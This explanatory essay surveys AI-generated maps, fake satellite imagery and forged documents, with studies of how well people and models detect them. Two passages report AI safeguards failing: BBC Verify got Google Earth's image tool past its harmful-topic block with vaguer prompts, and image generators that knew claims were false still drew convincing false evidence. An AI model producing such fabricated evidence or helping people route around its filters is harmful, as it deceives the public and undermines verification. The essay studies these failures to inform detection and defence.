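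Almost all the AI maps in warmapper's feed were of West Africa. He suggests this is because viewers know the region less well and fewer genuine maps of it are available. It is also quite possible, as he admits, that the algorithm simply shows him more of these maps. Bad maps of familiar places circulate too. Map of the Week's *Bad AI Maps* (2026) describes a widely shared travel map of Europe with two Hamburgs and a north–south route drawn from east to west.

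If warmapper is right, a shortage of genuine maps gives the model less to learn from and the viewer less to compare its maps with. Kang and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in the United States, where DALL·E 2 varied the outline of Wisconsin more than that of California, perhaps because its training data contained more maps of California.

In an invented example, 30% of generated maps of a familiar region contain a serious error and viewers notice 80% of those errors, so 6% of the maps mislead people. For an unfamiliar region, 60% of the maps contain a serious error and viewers notice only 20% of the errors, so 48% mislead people. The share of faulty maps is twice as high for the unfamiliar region, but the share that mislead people is eight times as high.

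### Which parts of a map the tools get right

You can't tell from individual blunders what generated maps are usually like, because people share the worst ones. Kacper Sobczak and Izabela Gołębiowska of the University of Warsaw made a more systematic collection for *Information Distortion and Cartographic Quality in AI-Generated Thematic Maps*, which they presented in Brno in September 2026. They generated 704 maps, 88 with each of eight popular tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Midjourney.

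The maps showed July temperatures, population density, political divisions and biomes (zones such as desert or rainforest). They covered areas ranging from the whole world to districts within a country. Each prompt named the topic, area, map type and a suitable colour scale, and asked for high contrast, a title, a legend, labels and borders. The researchers scored the maps on criteria from the cartographic literature, weighted by expert opinion about what matters most for correctness and credibility.

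The maps scored highest on titles, style, layout and coverage (whether the map shows the right area), and lowest on data, place names and borders. So the tools did best on the features people use to judge a map quickly, such as its title, colours and layout. Tang and colleagues found the same pattern in their test of infographics, where image models were good at titles and poor at drawing the data.

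The scores also fell into groups of criteria that tended to rise and fall together. Title and layout were in one group, informational features in another and spatial structure in a third, while coverage was separate. A map's layout is therefore a better guide to the quality of its title than to the quality of its data. The choice of tool made the biggest difference to quality, followed by the size of the area. Knowing which tool made a map would help a reader judge it, but this may not be clear from the map.

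The published abstract ranks these features but doesn't give their scores, so the gap between layout and data could be large or small. The low marks for data are not surprising, because the prompts, as the researchers describe them, asked for a map of population density without supplying any figures. The tools also had no direct connection to a reliable source of geographic data. Tang and colleagues had given their models the right numbers, but the Warsaw prompts are probably closer to what an ordinary user types.

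Sobczak and Gołębiowska also did not ask viewers what they believed. They plan to study which distortions make a map less credible. A wrong border might immediately destroy a viewer's trust, while a wrong population figure may not affect it because viewers can't see the error.

*National Candy Day (308/365)* (2026), from the ICA Commission on Map Design, describes a November 2026 map of each US state's favourite flavour of a gummy sweet. Asked to make the map, ChatGPT found no data and made some up, which it clearly disclosed. With three flavours to choose from, each state had a one-in-three chance of being right, so about 33 of the 50 would be wrong. Without the disclosure, a reader could not tell from the map which ones.

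### Whether cartographers can recognise generated maps

Affolter, Hurni and Wu (2025), researchers in Switzerland, tested whether professionals could tell a generated map from a real one. For *Generative AI in Map-Making*, they trained an image model to imitate three series of Swiss maps: the current national maps from the agency Swisstopo, the "Old National" maps of the 1950s to 1990s, and the Siegfried maps, published between 1879 and 1949. Unlike the tools in the Warsaw study, this model received real geographic data showing where the roads, rivers, buildings and woods were, and had to draw them in the right style.

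Eleven cartographers, with a median of seven years' experience, took part. They first compared two pairs of maps, each a real map and its imitation. Next they judged ten small squares, called tiles, one at a time. Last, they tried to identify which tiles were real and which were generated in a larger map pieced together from both. They had no time limit.

| Of the maps or tiles judged real, the share that were | Compared in pairs | Single tiles | Mixed map | Similarity to real maps (0–5) |
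|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swisstopo | 100% | 58% | 54% | 4.14 |
| Old National | 100% | 98% | 91% | 3.11 |
| Siegfried | 95% | 69% | 59% | 3.61 |

The cartographers almost never went wrong when they had the real map beside the imitation. With single tiles in the current Swisstopo style, they were close to guessing. They were also too suspicious of the real Swisstopo tiles, recognising only 51% as real. If half the tiles were real, these figures imply that they judged about 57% of all tiles correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

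The cartographers often accepted the Siegfried imitations, even though these tiles were inaccurate. Their average overlap score against the true positions of features was 0.3. This score is the area that two shapes share divided by the total area they cover together, so for two shapes of equal size, 0.3 means that only 46% of each one coincides with the other. Many of the cartographers explained that real historical maps are full of imperfections too. Because they expected an old map to look a bit rough, they couldn't treat roughness as a warning sign.

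The experiment is better evidence of how well people recognise AI than of how well they recognise errors. A Swisstopo tile that fooled the cartographers may have shown the real data fairly accurately, in which case accepting it did no harm. The maps also had no place names, because the researchers had blanked out the lettering during training to stop the model from producing gibberish. Lettering had given away the Idaho forecast. The percentages are rough because there were only eleven participants.

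Comparison is useful for checking other maps too. The cartographers went from near-guessing to near-certainty when they could see the original, and warmapper found the extra countries by opening Google Maps. Anyone can check national borders this way for free, but a map of last month's fighting, or of a street plan that doesn't exist yet, may have no original to compare it with. Eight of the eleven cartographers had ethical or practical concerns about relying on AI maps, and some warned that a misplaced border could start a political dispute.

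### The dispute over two Ohios

Since January 2026, Field and Muehlenhaus have published a map a day, made mostly or entirely by AI from written prompts. Some are jokes, such as a map of the United States made of pizzas. Others look like ordinary reference maps, including one that showed two Ohios. By the summer, other cartographers were objecting.

Daniel Huffman made the most pointed criticism. The map blogger Jonathan Crowe quotes him at length in *Gatekeepers, Luddites, Haters and AI-Generated Maps*, a post on The Map Room. Huffman accepts that everyone makes mistakes in their work and that the Commission did not intend to mislead people. He objects that it knew about the errors and kept posting the maps on social media without any warning. He argues that some lay readers will take the maps at face value, so the pair are "acting with professional negligence". Dylan Moriarty wanted a disclaimer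 on the maps because people might come across them out of context.

Field replied in July, in a series of posts that includes the ICA Commission on Map Design's *International Ranger Day (212/365)*. He wanted to record what AI does well and badly, and to see whether similar prompts would give better results later in the year. "We explicitly want the examples that have performed less than we would like", he wrote, arguing that correcting or hiding every failure would give a false picture of the technology. He added that people publish faulty maps with every kind of tool, and summed up his position on errors as "Caveat Emptor!" (buyer beware).

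He also refused to add a "Made with AI" label. Nobody labels maps as made with ordinary mapping software, and he thought a label would invite people to dismiss the maps without looking at them. The accompanying posts already explained the project. Field was also somewhat bitter because cartographers had attacked him years earlier for publicly criticising other people's bad maps. He said he would stop engaging with people who called the work negligent, and the pair might end the series early. They continued it, and in the prompt for a map of Norfolk he asked for a fish with a tail at each end so that critics would have an error to find.

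The need for failures is a good reason to make and keep the two-Ohio map, but a much weaker reason to circulate it without a note, since a caption pointing out the second Ohio would not harm the experiment. Such a note would answer Huffman's complaint better than a general AI label, which doesn't show where the error is. The comparison with ordinary software doesn't quite work either. A program that reads state borders from a standard file will not add a second Ohio, so readers have never had to look for one.

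Pictures often get separated from the posts that explain them, which weakens Field's point about context. Map of the Week could not establish where the map with two Hamburgs came from. *Important Summary Statement re "AI" in Mapping* (2026), a post on the map historian Matthew Edney's site Mapping as Process, endorses Crowe's criticisms and is illustrated with an AI image from social media. The post's author apologises for the missing credit, because he didn't know who had made or posted the image.

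Checking a map can also take longer than making it. Field said that one pictorial map, of the continents as tubs of ice cream, took less than 1 minute 38 seconds to make. Checking the names and positions of 50 states, at five seconds per state, would take more than four minutes. That is still very little time for a professional, and it would save each reader from doing the same work, which most won't do.

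The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because the Commission's leaders also hold the human responsible. Muehlenhaus (2026), in *Prompt Cartography as Method*, writes that people can't dismiss a misleading map as a machine's failure, since someone chose the sources, reviewed the result and decided to publish it. He warns that persuasive synthetic images can create "a false sense of authority", so he recommends a separate review stage before publication. For a map of Amelia Earhart's last flight, the Commission had ChatGPT draw a plain route map and checked it. The Commission then asked for the style of a mid-1900s explorer's map, warning that it would check the stops again. This order is sensible because errors are easier to see on a plain map.

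They disagree more deeply about who should be making maps. The ICA Commission on Map Design's *Web Mapper GPT* announces a free tool that makes interactive maps for people who can't code or handle data. The Commission, which says its mission is "to help all people design and produce better maps", argues that many people who need a map have no training and must either hire an expert or make a poor one themselves. That helps a small charity or a parish council. The Map Room quotes a working mapmaker, Antonio Antoine, who saw the same prospect as "a race to the bottom" because untrained people would not be accountable for bad maps.

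Crowe makes the sharper objection that if good results depend on skilled prompting and expert checking, the tool has not opened mapmaking to everyone. Field's later remarks somewhat support this. In the ICA Commission on Map Design's *National Pizza with the Works except Anchovies Day (316/365)*, a page of posts from November 2026, Field says that many of the project's loudest critics now use AI themselves. He blames poor maps on the people who write the prompts, and says that expertise is "more critical now than ever before".

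The technology may remove some of the errors that started the argument. By November the Commission reported that errors were falling fast, and when Field asked for a map of the midterm elections, ChatGPT wrote a working interactive web map without being told to. A map built from code can take its borders from a proper file, which would prevent errors such as a second Ohio. But Web Mapper also offers to find or build the data when the user has none. A beginner could then get a map with correct borders and invented figures, and no misplaced country to make them suspicious.

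## Generated satellite images

Viewers know that people draw maps, but a satellite image looks like something an instrument recorded. Few viewers can visit the place to check it. Journalists and investigators also use satellite images to test other claims, so a convincing fake can mislead people who are trying to catch fakes.

Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat said in NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) that satellite imagery has been "kind of a safe bet" for verifying events. Companies and institutions usually control the pictures, and a view from hundreds of miles up used to be hard to imitate. The analyst Brady Africk points out in DW's *Fact check* (2026) that being difficult to take does not make a picture difficult to fake, though many people assume it does. Taking a real satellite picture is expensive, which makes it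 seem trustworthy, but a forger only has to copy the result. Most viewers have seen too few of these pictures to notice a changed detail.

In a post quoted in jmason.ie's *How to plant a nuclear plant in Iran* (2026), the Dutch researcher Henk van Ess explained that image checkers compare a photograph of, say, a bombed hospital with a reference picture of the same place. "Dated is the whole trick", he wrote, because a dated picture can prove when something appeared. In July 2014 Russia's defence ministry presented satellite images about the downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine. Bellingcat compared them with dated Google Earth pictures and found that the landscape did not match the dates the ministry had given.

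### Google Earth's image generator

On 30 July 2026, Google added its image model Nano Banana 2 to the web version of Google Earth. In *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, Horowitz (2026) suggested using the model to show Pompeii in 78 A.D., a shopping district on an empty lot in Tokyo or a cabin by a lake.

A user zoomed in on a place, clicked "Create image" and typed a description. The tool captured the current view and gave it to the model as a base, according to Google's *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*. The generated image kept the light, angle and colours of the real scene. Google put a visible and an invisible watermark on every image. Users could not download the images directly, according to its instructions, but they could still take screenshots.

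Van Ess asked for images of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran, a crash in Amsterdam and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, and told NPR that "nothing was refused". NPR's own journalists generated images of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and the US Capitol flooded. According to BOOM's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?*, BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, generated images of a collapsed Eiffel Tower and Russian tanks in Kyiv. It found that slightly vaguer prompts got past Google's block on harmful topics. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), a nuclear weapons researcher put a fake image of a Russian missile silo beside a real one and challenged readers to tell them apart.

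Investigators objected partly because faking such images had become faster. It used to take several steps, and Godin expected more fakes now that it took one. They objected even more to where Google had put the feature. Van Ess complained that people could now make fakes "inside the thing people use to check whether pictures are true", and told BBC Verify that such a fake "inherits the credibility of the map it was born on".

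Google first defended the tool, saying on Thursday that it blocked harmful topics and that anyone unsure about an image could use the Gemini app or Google Lens to check for SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. The Federation of American Scientists replied that a casual viewer would not bother to check.

Google withdrew the feature on Friday. In a statement reproduced in *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026), Google acknowledged that "people uniquely trust Google Earth for a reliable view of the world". It said that geospatial professionals had found the tool useful, but that other people had shared screenshots that appeared to break its rules. It also stressed that generated images had never been visible to others in the main version of Google Earth.

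That limits the damage in an important way, because nobody had altered the shared record. It doesn't help someone who sees only a screenshot on social media, since a cropped fake and a genuine view look alike. Google called the withdrawal a rollback "while we work on implementing stronger guardrails", but did not say what those would block. *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* (Hong, 2026) reports that Google did not immediately answer when Hong asked whether the feature would return.

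### The radar that was in another country

Five months earlier, forgers had faked a satellite image without the new tool. On 28 February 2026, as the US-Israeli war with Iran began, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had completely destroyed an American early-warning radar in Qatar. The Tehran Times, a state-aligned newspaper, posted two satellite images on X that supposedly showed the radar before and after the attack. DW counted more than 950,000 views of the post. The manipulated picture went on to get millions of views in several languages, according to *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, an AFP report in Dawn.

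The "before" picture was genuine but showed the wrong country. It matched a Google Earth image of the US naval base in Manama, Bahrain, dated 10 February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles. The match disproved the caption but did not yet prove that the damage in the other picture was fake, since someone might have mislabelled real pictures of Bahrain.

The parked cars showed that the "after" picture was fake. A row of them stood in exactly the same places as in the genuine picture, so they would have had to stay there for a year and remain undisturbed by an attack that wrecked the buildings around them. Some buildings had also changed shape. Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, noticed structures at the top and bottom of the picture that were missing from the "before" version.

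Google's detector also found a SynthID watermark, which showed that Google's AI had made all or part of the picture. ImageWhisperer, another detection tool, flagged repetitive debris unlike that of a real blast. DW warns that such tools sometimes wrongly flag genuine images, so the debris is weaker evidence than the cars or the watermark.

The last check used other satellite images, from Planet Labs and Airbus, published by The New York Times. They showed that Iran had damaged the base in Bahrain, though not in the way the fake showed. A reader who heard only that the picture was fake could easily have concluded that the base was unharmed.

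None of this settled whether Iran had hit the radar in Qatar. Writing in *Fact Check* on 3 March, Thompson (2026) found no confirmation from US or Qatari officials or from new satellite images. Thompson was checking a second, cruder fake of the same radar, which showed a single eight-sided antenna. The real building has three round antennas, as anyone could see on Google Maps or in an artist's impression published in 2017.

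The forger's mistakes made the Bahrain picture easier to check. If the forger had named the right base, removed the cars and kept the buildings straight, the archive would have shown only that the base existed and used to be intact, which would also be true if the attack were real. A checker would then have needed the watermark or a newer picture from another satellite to expose the fake.

Newer pictures were scarce during the war. Planet blocked the release of its Middle East imagery at the request of the Trump administration, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and other companies also restricted access to keep their pictures from being used for targeting. The Decoder noted that the resulting gaps helped fakes spread. The restrictions made fakes harder to reject just when demand for pictures of the damage was highest.

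Other wartime fakes had simpler faults. An account that used stolen logos to pose as the Chinese satellite intelligence company MizarVision posted a picture of a Qatari refinery with several plumes of smoke. All the explosions were at almost the same stage, which suggested that someone had copied and pasted one plume. A picture of a supposed strike on an aircraft painted on the ground in Iran had gibberish coordinates, much like the invented towns on the Idaho forecast map. The satellite company Vantor could use its own imagery to disprove pictures of a burning terminal at Niamey airport in Niger.

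### The Mountains of Kong

People believed false maps long before computers. Cheshire (2026), in *Adding an AI tool to Google Earth shook our trust in maps*, uses the Mountains of Kong to show how long an error can last on trusted maps. The cartographer James Rennell drew the range after the explorer Mungo Park returned from West Africa in the 1790s, and extended it far beyond anywhere Park had been. Other mapmakers copied Rennell, and serious doubts grew only towards the end of the nineteenth century. A French officer, Louis-Gustave Binger, went to the area in 1887–88 and found no such mountains. Cheshire, a professor of cartography at University College London, was amazed to find them in the index of an Oxford atlas from 1936.

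Cheshire argues that mapmakers built up public trust over centuries and that Google risked it for a novelty. In the full article, which Stuff republished, he also describes asking ChatGPT for a satellite image of a flooded London. The result looked plausible, but comparing it with Google Earth exposed misshapen buildings and wonky roads. Had he edited a real image instead, the surroundings would still have matched, and a checker would have had far fewer errors to find. The Bahrain fake suggests that editing a real image helps a forger only partly, because its maker did so and still ended up with warped buildings.

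The story of Kong also supports the opposite view, that AI has added little to an old problem. GIJN mentions invented places that mapmakers put on paper maps, partly to protect their copyright. Even critics of Google's tool accept that people doctored satellite images before and could get similar results with other tools. Two of them, anlen and Gregory (2026), say so in *Google Earth AI Fiasco Underscores Why Tech Firms Must Listen*, although the human rights group they work for, WITNESS, had warned about synthetic evidence of this kind in 2024.

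The photographic record was never complete either. The Federation of American Scientists found in 2018 that the Russian company Yandex had blurred more than 300 military sites in Israel and Turkey. It has also found that Google blurred bases and prisons in France and Belgium, and a Dutch company once sold the federation a doctored image of an air base. Researchers could usually work around this, because blurring draws attention to a site and a platform in another country often shows it clearly.

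Checking is far easier than it was in Binger's day. He had to mount an expedition to show that a mountain range on the map did not exist, whereas anyone who knew where to look could compare the Bahrain picture with Google Earth for free. As long as companies keep generated images out of the archive, comparison will still expose pictures with the wrong place or date. It will help much less with a well-made picture of something that supposedly happened yesterday.

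The Federation raises the worse possibility that a government could press a mapping company to replace a missile silo in its images with something harmless instead of blurring it. There would then be no blur to arouse suspicion. Other countries' intelligence agencies would not be fooled, but outside researchers who rely on public platforms might be. The Federation gives no example of a company doing this with generative AI.

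Ed Parsons, who used to work on mapping at Google, argued that if anything on the screen could be AI-generated, people could trust nothing on it (quoted in The Map Room's *Geospatial Trust Is Hard to Win and Terrifyingly Easy to Lose*, 2026). Investigators have nevertheless kept using public mapping platforms, as Vandermeersch (2026) did for Bellingcat in November in *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran*. But investigators know how to compare sources and dates, so their continued trust is weak evidence of what the public believes.

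### Genuine pictures dismissed as fake

Easy forgery also gives people an excuse to reject real evidence, an effect researchers call the liar's dividend. Van Ess wrote that an official who wants to dismiss a photograph of an atrocity as AI doesn't need Google's tool, but needs "everyone to know the tool exists." Godin expected governments to call genuine satellite images fake more often.

People already dismiss real, ordinary photographs as AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes a picture of rows of small graves that Iran's foreign minister posted after US strikes hit a school in Minab. Some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad immediately called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed it was authentic. In another case, Bluesky users accused Saeed Ismail, a displaced man raising money in Gaza, of being AI-generated because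 the embroidered English on his blanket was garbled. Cheap textiles often have such lettering, but Ismail spent hours arguing that he was real.

His accusers rejected a real person because of a cue that does expose some generated images. Anlen and Gregory also saw people dismiss genuine evidence as AI-generated during the Iran war, sometimes using technical-looking analyses.

The evidence is weaker for satellite images. The photographs of the graves and the blanket were taken on the ground, and both cases came before Google's tool. Godin and van Ess were making predictions, and neither cited a government that had used the tool's existence to dismiss a real satellite image. AI is also not the only reason for disbelief. Alimardani and Rigot write that, during the attacks of June 2025, many Iranians assumed their government was inventing or exaggerating the death toll because it had lied to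 them for decades.

Some extra doubt about satellite pictures is reasonable, even when no dishonest official encourages it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is an even chance that an air force has bombed a certain hospital. If it has, there is a 90% chance that a satellite picture of the crater will circulate. If it hasn't, there is a 1% chance that a fake will circulate. A viewer who sees such a picture should then be 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.01), or about 99%, sure that the bombing happened. If easier tools raise the chance of a fake to 30%, the viewer should be only 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30), or 75%, sure. This loss of confidence applies to genuine pictures as much as to fakes, until somebody finds a second picture for comparison.

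## Fabricated notices, receipts and dashboards

A receipt, a school notice or a screenshot of a company's sales dashboard often has no public counterpart, so the recipient must either ask the issuer or go by how it looks. A satellite image is easier to check because someone who doubts it can look for another picture of the same place. Forging such documents used to take some skill with image-editing software. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* shows flight cancellations, bank transfers, university degrees and prescriptions that OpenAI's GPT-4o could produce in seconds.

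### Credible form and credible circulation

*SYNCRED-BENCH* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why a fabricated document can look genuine. One is credible form, such as the layout of a government notice or a news page. The other is credible circulation, the marks that genuine documents pick up as people copy and share them. These include scan shadows, curved paper, glare on a photographed screen and blur from a website's image compression.

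A forged notice postponing an exam could be a clean document with a letterhead, a reference number and a seal, or a crooked phone photo of the same notice on a creased sheet on a noticeboard. The photo looks worse, but it suggests how the sender came to have the notice. It also gives the viewer an innocent explanation for faults, since a poor photo could make a real seal look smudged.

Readers who have stopped trusting polish can't safely trust roughness instead. A scan shadow used to be some evidence that someone had scanned a real sheet of paper, but a text-to-image model can now draw one if prompted.

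To test how well people and software recognise such fakes, Yang and colleagues made 600 images with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, 100 each of news layouts, official notices, websites and apps, certificates and receipts, charts and dashboards, and exam or admissions papers. The images made false claims in Chinese or English and imitated seven forms in which such images circulate, from clean screenshots to faxes. The researchers threw out images with obvious faults, so the set resembles what a careful forger would send rather than the model's average output. They also collected 450 real images of the same kinds from the web.

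Commercial *multimodal models*, which are language models that can also take in images, were worse at detecting some fakes and better at detecting others, depending on how the images seemed to have been circulated. Their detection rate was 11 percentage points lower than for clean versions when the fakes looked like photographs of screens, 10 points lower when they were cropped and 6.5 points lower when they looked like phone photos. But it was 4 points higher for fakes that looked like scans and 9 points higher for those that looked like faxes. Compression alone made almost no difference.

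One generated image showed a chart on a conference-room screen, with the heads of an audience in front. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified it as a real photograph with 97% confidence, citing "slight motion blur" and projector glare. When models mistook fakes for real images, 66% of their explanations mentioned structured layouts or templates, and 46% mentioned camera angle or lighting. These explanations are weak evidence of what determined the models' answers.

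### How many fakes people and models caught

Twenty university students judged 100 of the fakes and 100 of the real images, with five students judging each image. Individually, they flagged 60% of the fakes and 36% of the real images. By majority vote, they flagged 63% of the fakes and 27% of the real images. The best student was right 78% of the time and the worst 44%, which is worse than random guessing.

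Yang and colleagues also tested 15 multimodal models. A model can catch every fake by flagging everything, so the researchers compared the models at a false positive rate of at most 5%. If a model exceeded that limit, they counted only its most confident flags. On average, the models then caught 10.5% of the fakes.

The models varied widely around that average. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 69.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 55.3%, while the other 13 averaged 2.5%. Several dropped to zero because they were as confident about their false alarms as about their correct flags. The table gives some of the rates before adjustment for the limit.

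| Share flagged as AI-generated | All fakes | Fake charts and dashboards | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 76% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.3% | 51% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7% | 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.5% | 2% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 86.3% | 95% | 79.6% |
| Average of the 15 models | 31.2% | 24.7% | 17.1% |
| Hive AI, a commercial detector | 75.2% | 76% | 0.9% |

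Fake charts and dashboards were harder for the models to detect than most other forms. Eight of the 15 models caught at most 12% of them, and only websites and apps had a lower average (23.3%). Certificates and receipts were the easiest, at 49.5%. Dashboards may be harder because a real one is a clean, computer-drawn image, so a fake has no paper or lighting that could look wrong.

The test also covers only part of the problem with charts, because it checks whether an AI generated the image, not whether the numbers are true. If someone makes a spreadsheet chart from invented sales figures and takes a screenshot, a perfect detector will correctly report that no image model made it.

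The results for software may soon be out of date. All the fakes came from one image model, and a detector that learns the patterns in that model's images could do much better. The technical report *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports that a newer detector was 95.77% accurate on GPT-Image-2 pictures, though that test was not specifically about documents. The benchmark itself may also have caused some of the false alarms, because the researchers used editing software to make some of the real images look faxed or cropped.

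### How often a flag is right

Half of the images in the students' test were fake, so most of their flags were right. At the majority-vote rates, 63 of every 90 flagged images (70%) were fake. In most offices, the share of fakes is much less than half.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents are fake. A panel that performs as well as the students will catch about 32 of the fakes (0.63 × 50) and miss about 18. It will also flag about 257 genuine documents (0.27 × 950), so only about one in nine of its 288 flags will be correct.

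| Per 1,000 documents, 50 of them fake | Fakes caught | Genuine documents flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, majority vote | 32 | 257 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 38 | 48% |
| Hive AI | 38 | 9 | 81% |

The three catch similar numbers of fakes and differ mainly in how many false alarms they raise. If checking a flagged document with its issuer takes 20 minutes, following up the students' flags will take 96 hours, or about three hours per fake found. Following up Hive's will take about 15 hours, or 25 minutes per fake. But Hive's false positive rate is uncertain because it is based on only four wrongly flagged images out of 450 real ones. If Hive had wrongly flagged eight, the share of its flags that are right would fall from 81% to 69%.

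The students' flags would still be of some use. A flagged document has an 11% chance of being fake, up from 5% before anyone looked at it, and an unflagged one has a chance of less than 3%. A flag might justify a phone call, but it is far too weak a basis for accusing someone of fraud. For the flags to be right even half the time, 30% of the documents would have to be fake.

### Receipts, damage photos and loan documents

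False alarms matter a good deal when the document is someone's evidence. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, studied pictures like those people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as cracked phones, spoiled food, dented cars and receipts. They collected 200 real photographs, had GPT-4o describe each one, and gave the descriptions to six image models to produce 1,200 imitations. 136 people with no special training each judged ten real and ten generated pictures.

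The participants missed 35% of the fakes and rejected 36% of the real photographs. They caught 93% of the pictures from the weakest image model but only 48.5% of those from the strongest, Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Even with that model they did slightly better than guessing, though not nearly well enough to settle a dispute. Someone guessing would flag real and generated pictures equally often, but the participants flagged only 36% of the real ones. Tan and colleagues slightly understate this ability when they call the result indistinguishable from chance.

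Receipts caused the most false alarms, with participants calling 51% of the real ones fake. They checked the lettering, but they also took creases and blur as signs of a fake. One person objected that a receipt was "warped, not a clean rectangle", though thermal paper often warps. In the SynCred-Bench test, by contrast, multimodal models had accepted fakes partly because they looked like casual photographs. Image models can now draw both clean and crumpled paper, so neither creases nor a casual look helps much in telling real images from fakes.

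Looking for longer didn't help either. The fastest fifth of answers took about 12 seconds and were right 72% of the time, while the slowest fifth took about two minutes and were right 61% of the time. People probably spent longer on the harder pictures, so this doesn't mean that answering quickly improves accuracy, but it does suggest that looking longer won't resolve a difficult case.

Four multimodal models tested on the same pictures never rejected a real one, but on average they caught only 6% of the fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They also missed faults that can only be noticed by knowing how people behave. One fake, presented as evidence of spoiled food, showed burnt toast served with freshly chopped tomatoes. A participant pointed out that nobody would plate it that way, but all four models confidently classified it as real.

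Some fakes contain errors that readers can find without judging appearance. In *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) generated 935 receipts with older OpenAI models and mixed them with 300 real ones. The researchers prompted for correct sums, but the image model drew the numbers without calculating them. In their example, the items add up to $24.74, but the printed subtotal is $24.99. A Claude model reported wrong sums on 97% of the generated receipts. It flagged 97% of the generated receipts and 7% of the real ones as fake.

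Thirty people rated how realistic the same receipts looked, taking a median of 14 seconds each. If a score of 3 out of 5 or lower counts as a flag, they caught 77% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of the real receipts. The researchers asked them to judge only appearance, so the result shows what a clerk misses by glancing at a receipt without checking the arithmetic.

Wrong sums are a temporary weakness, because a better model can avoid them and a forger can correct them. A forger can also start from a real document and change only what matters. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports that in one such test, people correctly identified receipts and forms altered with GPT-Image-2 only 50.1% of the time.

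Professionals may do little better by eye. For *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents replace the name, address and account details in 47 genuine bank statements, payslips and tax forms, producing 134 forged files for three fictitious loan applicants. Three people with loan-review experience each checked one applicant's files, without knowing that anything was forged.

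Only 14 of the reviewers' 132 judgments (10.6%) identified a real sign of forgery. All 14 concerned identifiers that didn't match, such as an account number that changed partway through a statement. The reviewers also complained that some transactions looked cropped and some backgrounds looked inconsistent, but the genuine statements looked that way too.

| Where the identifiers disagreed | Files judged | Forgeries spotted |
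|---|---|---|
| Within one file | 23 | 9 |
| Only between files | 78 | 5 |
| Nowhere | 31 | 0 |

Editing had introduced these mismatches by accident, and the researchers knowingly left them in. If a forger had corrected them, the reviewers would have found nothing wrong in the documents and would have needed to contact the bank or employer.

Three reviewers are far too few to give a rate for the profession, and the study comes from Scam.ai, a company with a commercial interest in the problem. The reviewers also had little reason to be thorough. They were paid $25 or $30 to review about 45 files in a job advertised as taking one to three hours, and even three hours would have left only about four minutes per file. But the study is more realistic than the others in one respect, since loan reviewers don't normally expect most of their files to be forged.

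Some specialists think the danger is exaggerated. Vinogradov (2026) found in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* that publicly available image models could copy the look of identity documents but not the features that forensic examiners check. Border officers with the right equipment could therefore catch such forgeries, but a landlord who receives a photo of a passport by email is less likely to.

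In ICAEW's *Expenses fraud*, an article from a British accountancy body, a practitioner called Pay says he has yet to see an AI-generated receipt that would fool him, though he wouldn't know about any that had. He argues more convincingly that an organisation is only really in trouble if it approves claims without checking them, and that it should have been reviewing them properly anyway. A reviewer who asks whether the employee was in that city on that day doesn't need to judge whether the receipt looks genuine.

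### False claims that image generators can recognise

Companies that run image generators could also stop some fakes before anyone has to detect them. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Claims, Credible Images*, tested whether four commercial generators would block such fakes. They wrote 1,000 false claims about real people, places and organisations, and requested each in ten formats, including newspaper pages, official documents and phone alerts. They counted a request as fulfilled only if another model judged that the picture conveyed the claim fully and accurately. Separately, they asked the generators whether each claim was true.

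| | Claims recognised as false when asked | Direct requests fulfilled | Attempts stopped when told to verify first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 100% | 77% | 76% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 100% | 56% | 93% |
| Grok Imagen 2.0 | 58% | 89% | 36% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash | 46% | 73% | 68% |

GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 identified every claim as false when asked, yet produced convincing evidence for most of them on request. The researchers attribute this to safeguards that screen for visual content such as violence or nudity, rather than for false claims. A picture of a newspaper page contains nothing offensive, even if its headline is false.

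Telling the generator to check the claim before drawing helped a good deal, especially with the two that had recognised all the claims as false. It helped least with Grok Imagen 2.0, which had missed many of them. The stopped attempts include some pictures that failed to convey the whole claim, as well as refusals. This probably explains why the share of attempts Seedream 5.0 Flash stopped was higher than the share of claims it recognised as false.

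GPT-Image-2 fulfilled 94% of the requests for social media posts but only 24% of the requests for documentary photographs. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign of stronger safeguards for photographs. Another possible reason is that it's hard to make a complete claim with a photograph that has no headline or caption.

A model may be able to verify that a government has not cancelled an election, but it can't verify that a particular person bought a $60 lunch last Tuesday. Most fakes that cost an employer or insurer money are like the lunch receipt, so verification by the model would protect the public from false news more than it would protect a claims department from false receipts.

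### Whether better fakes mean more deception

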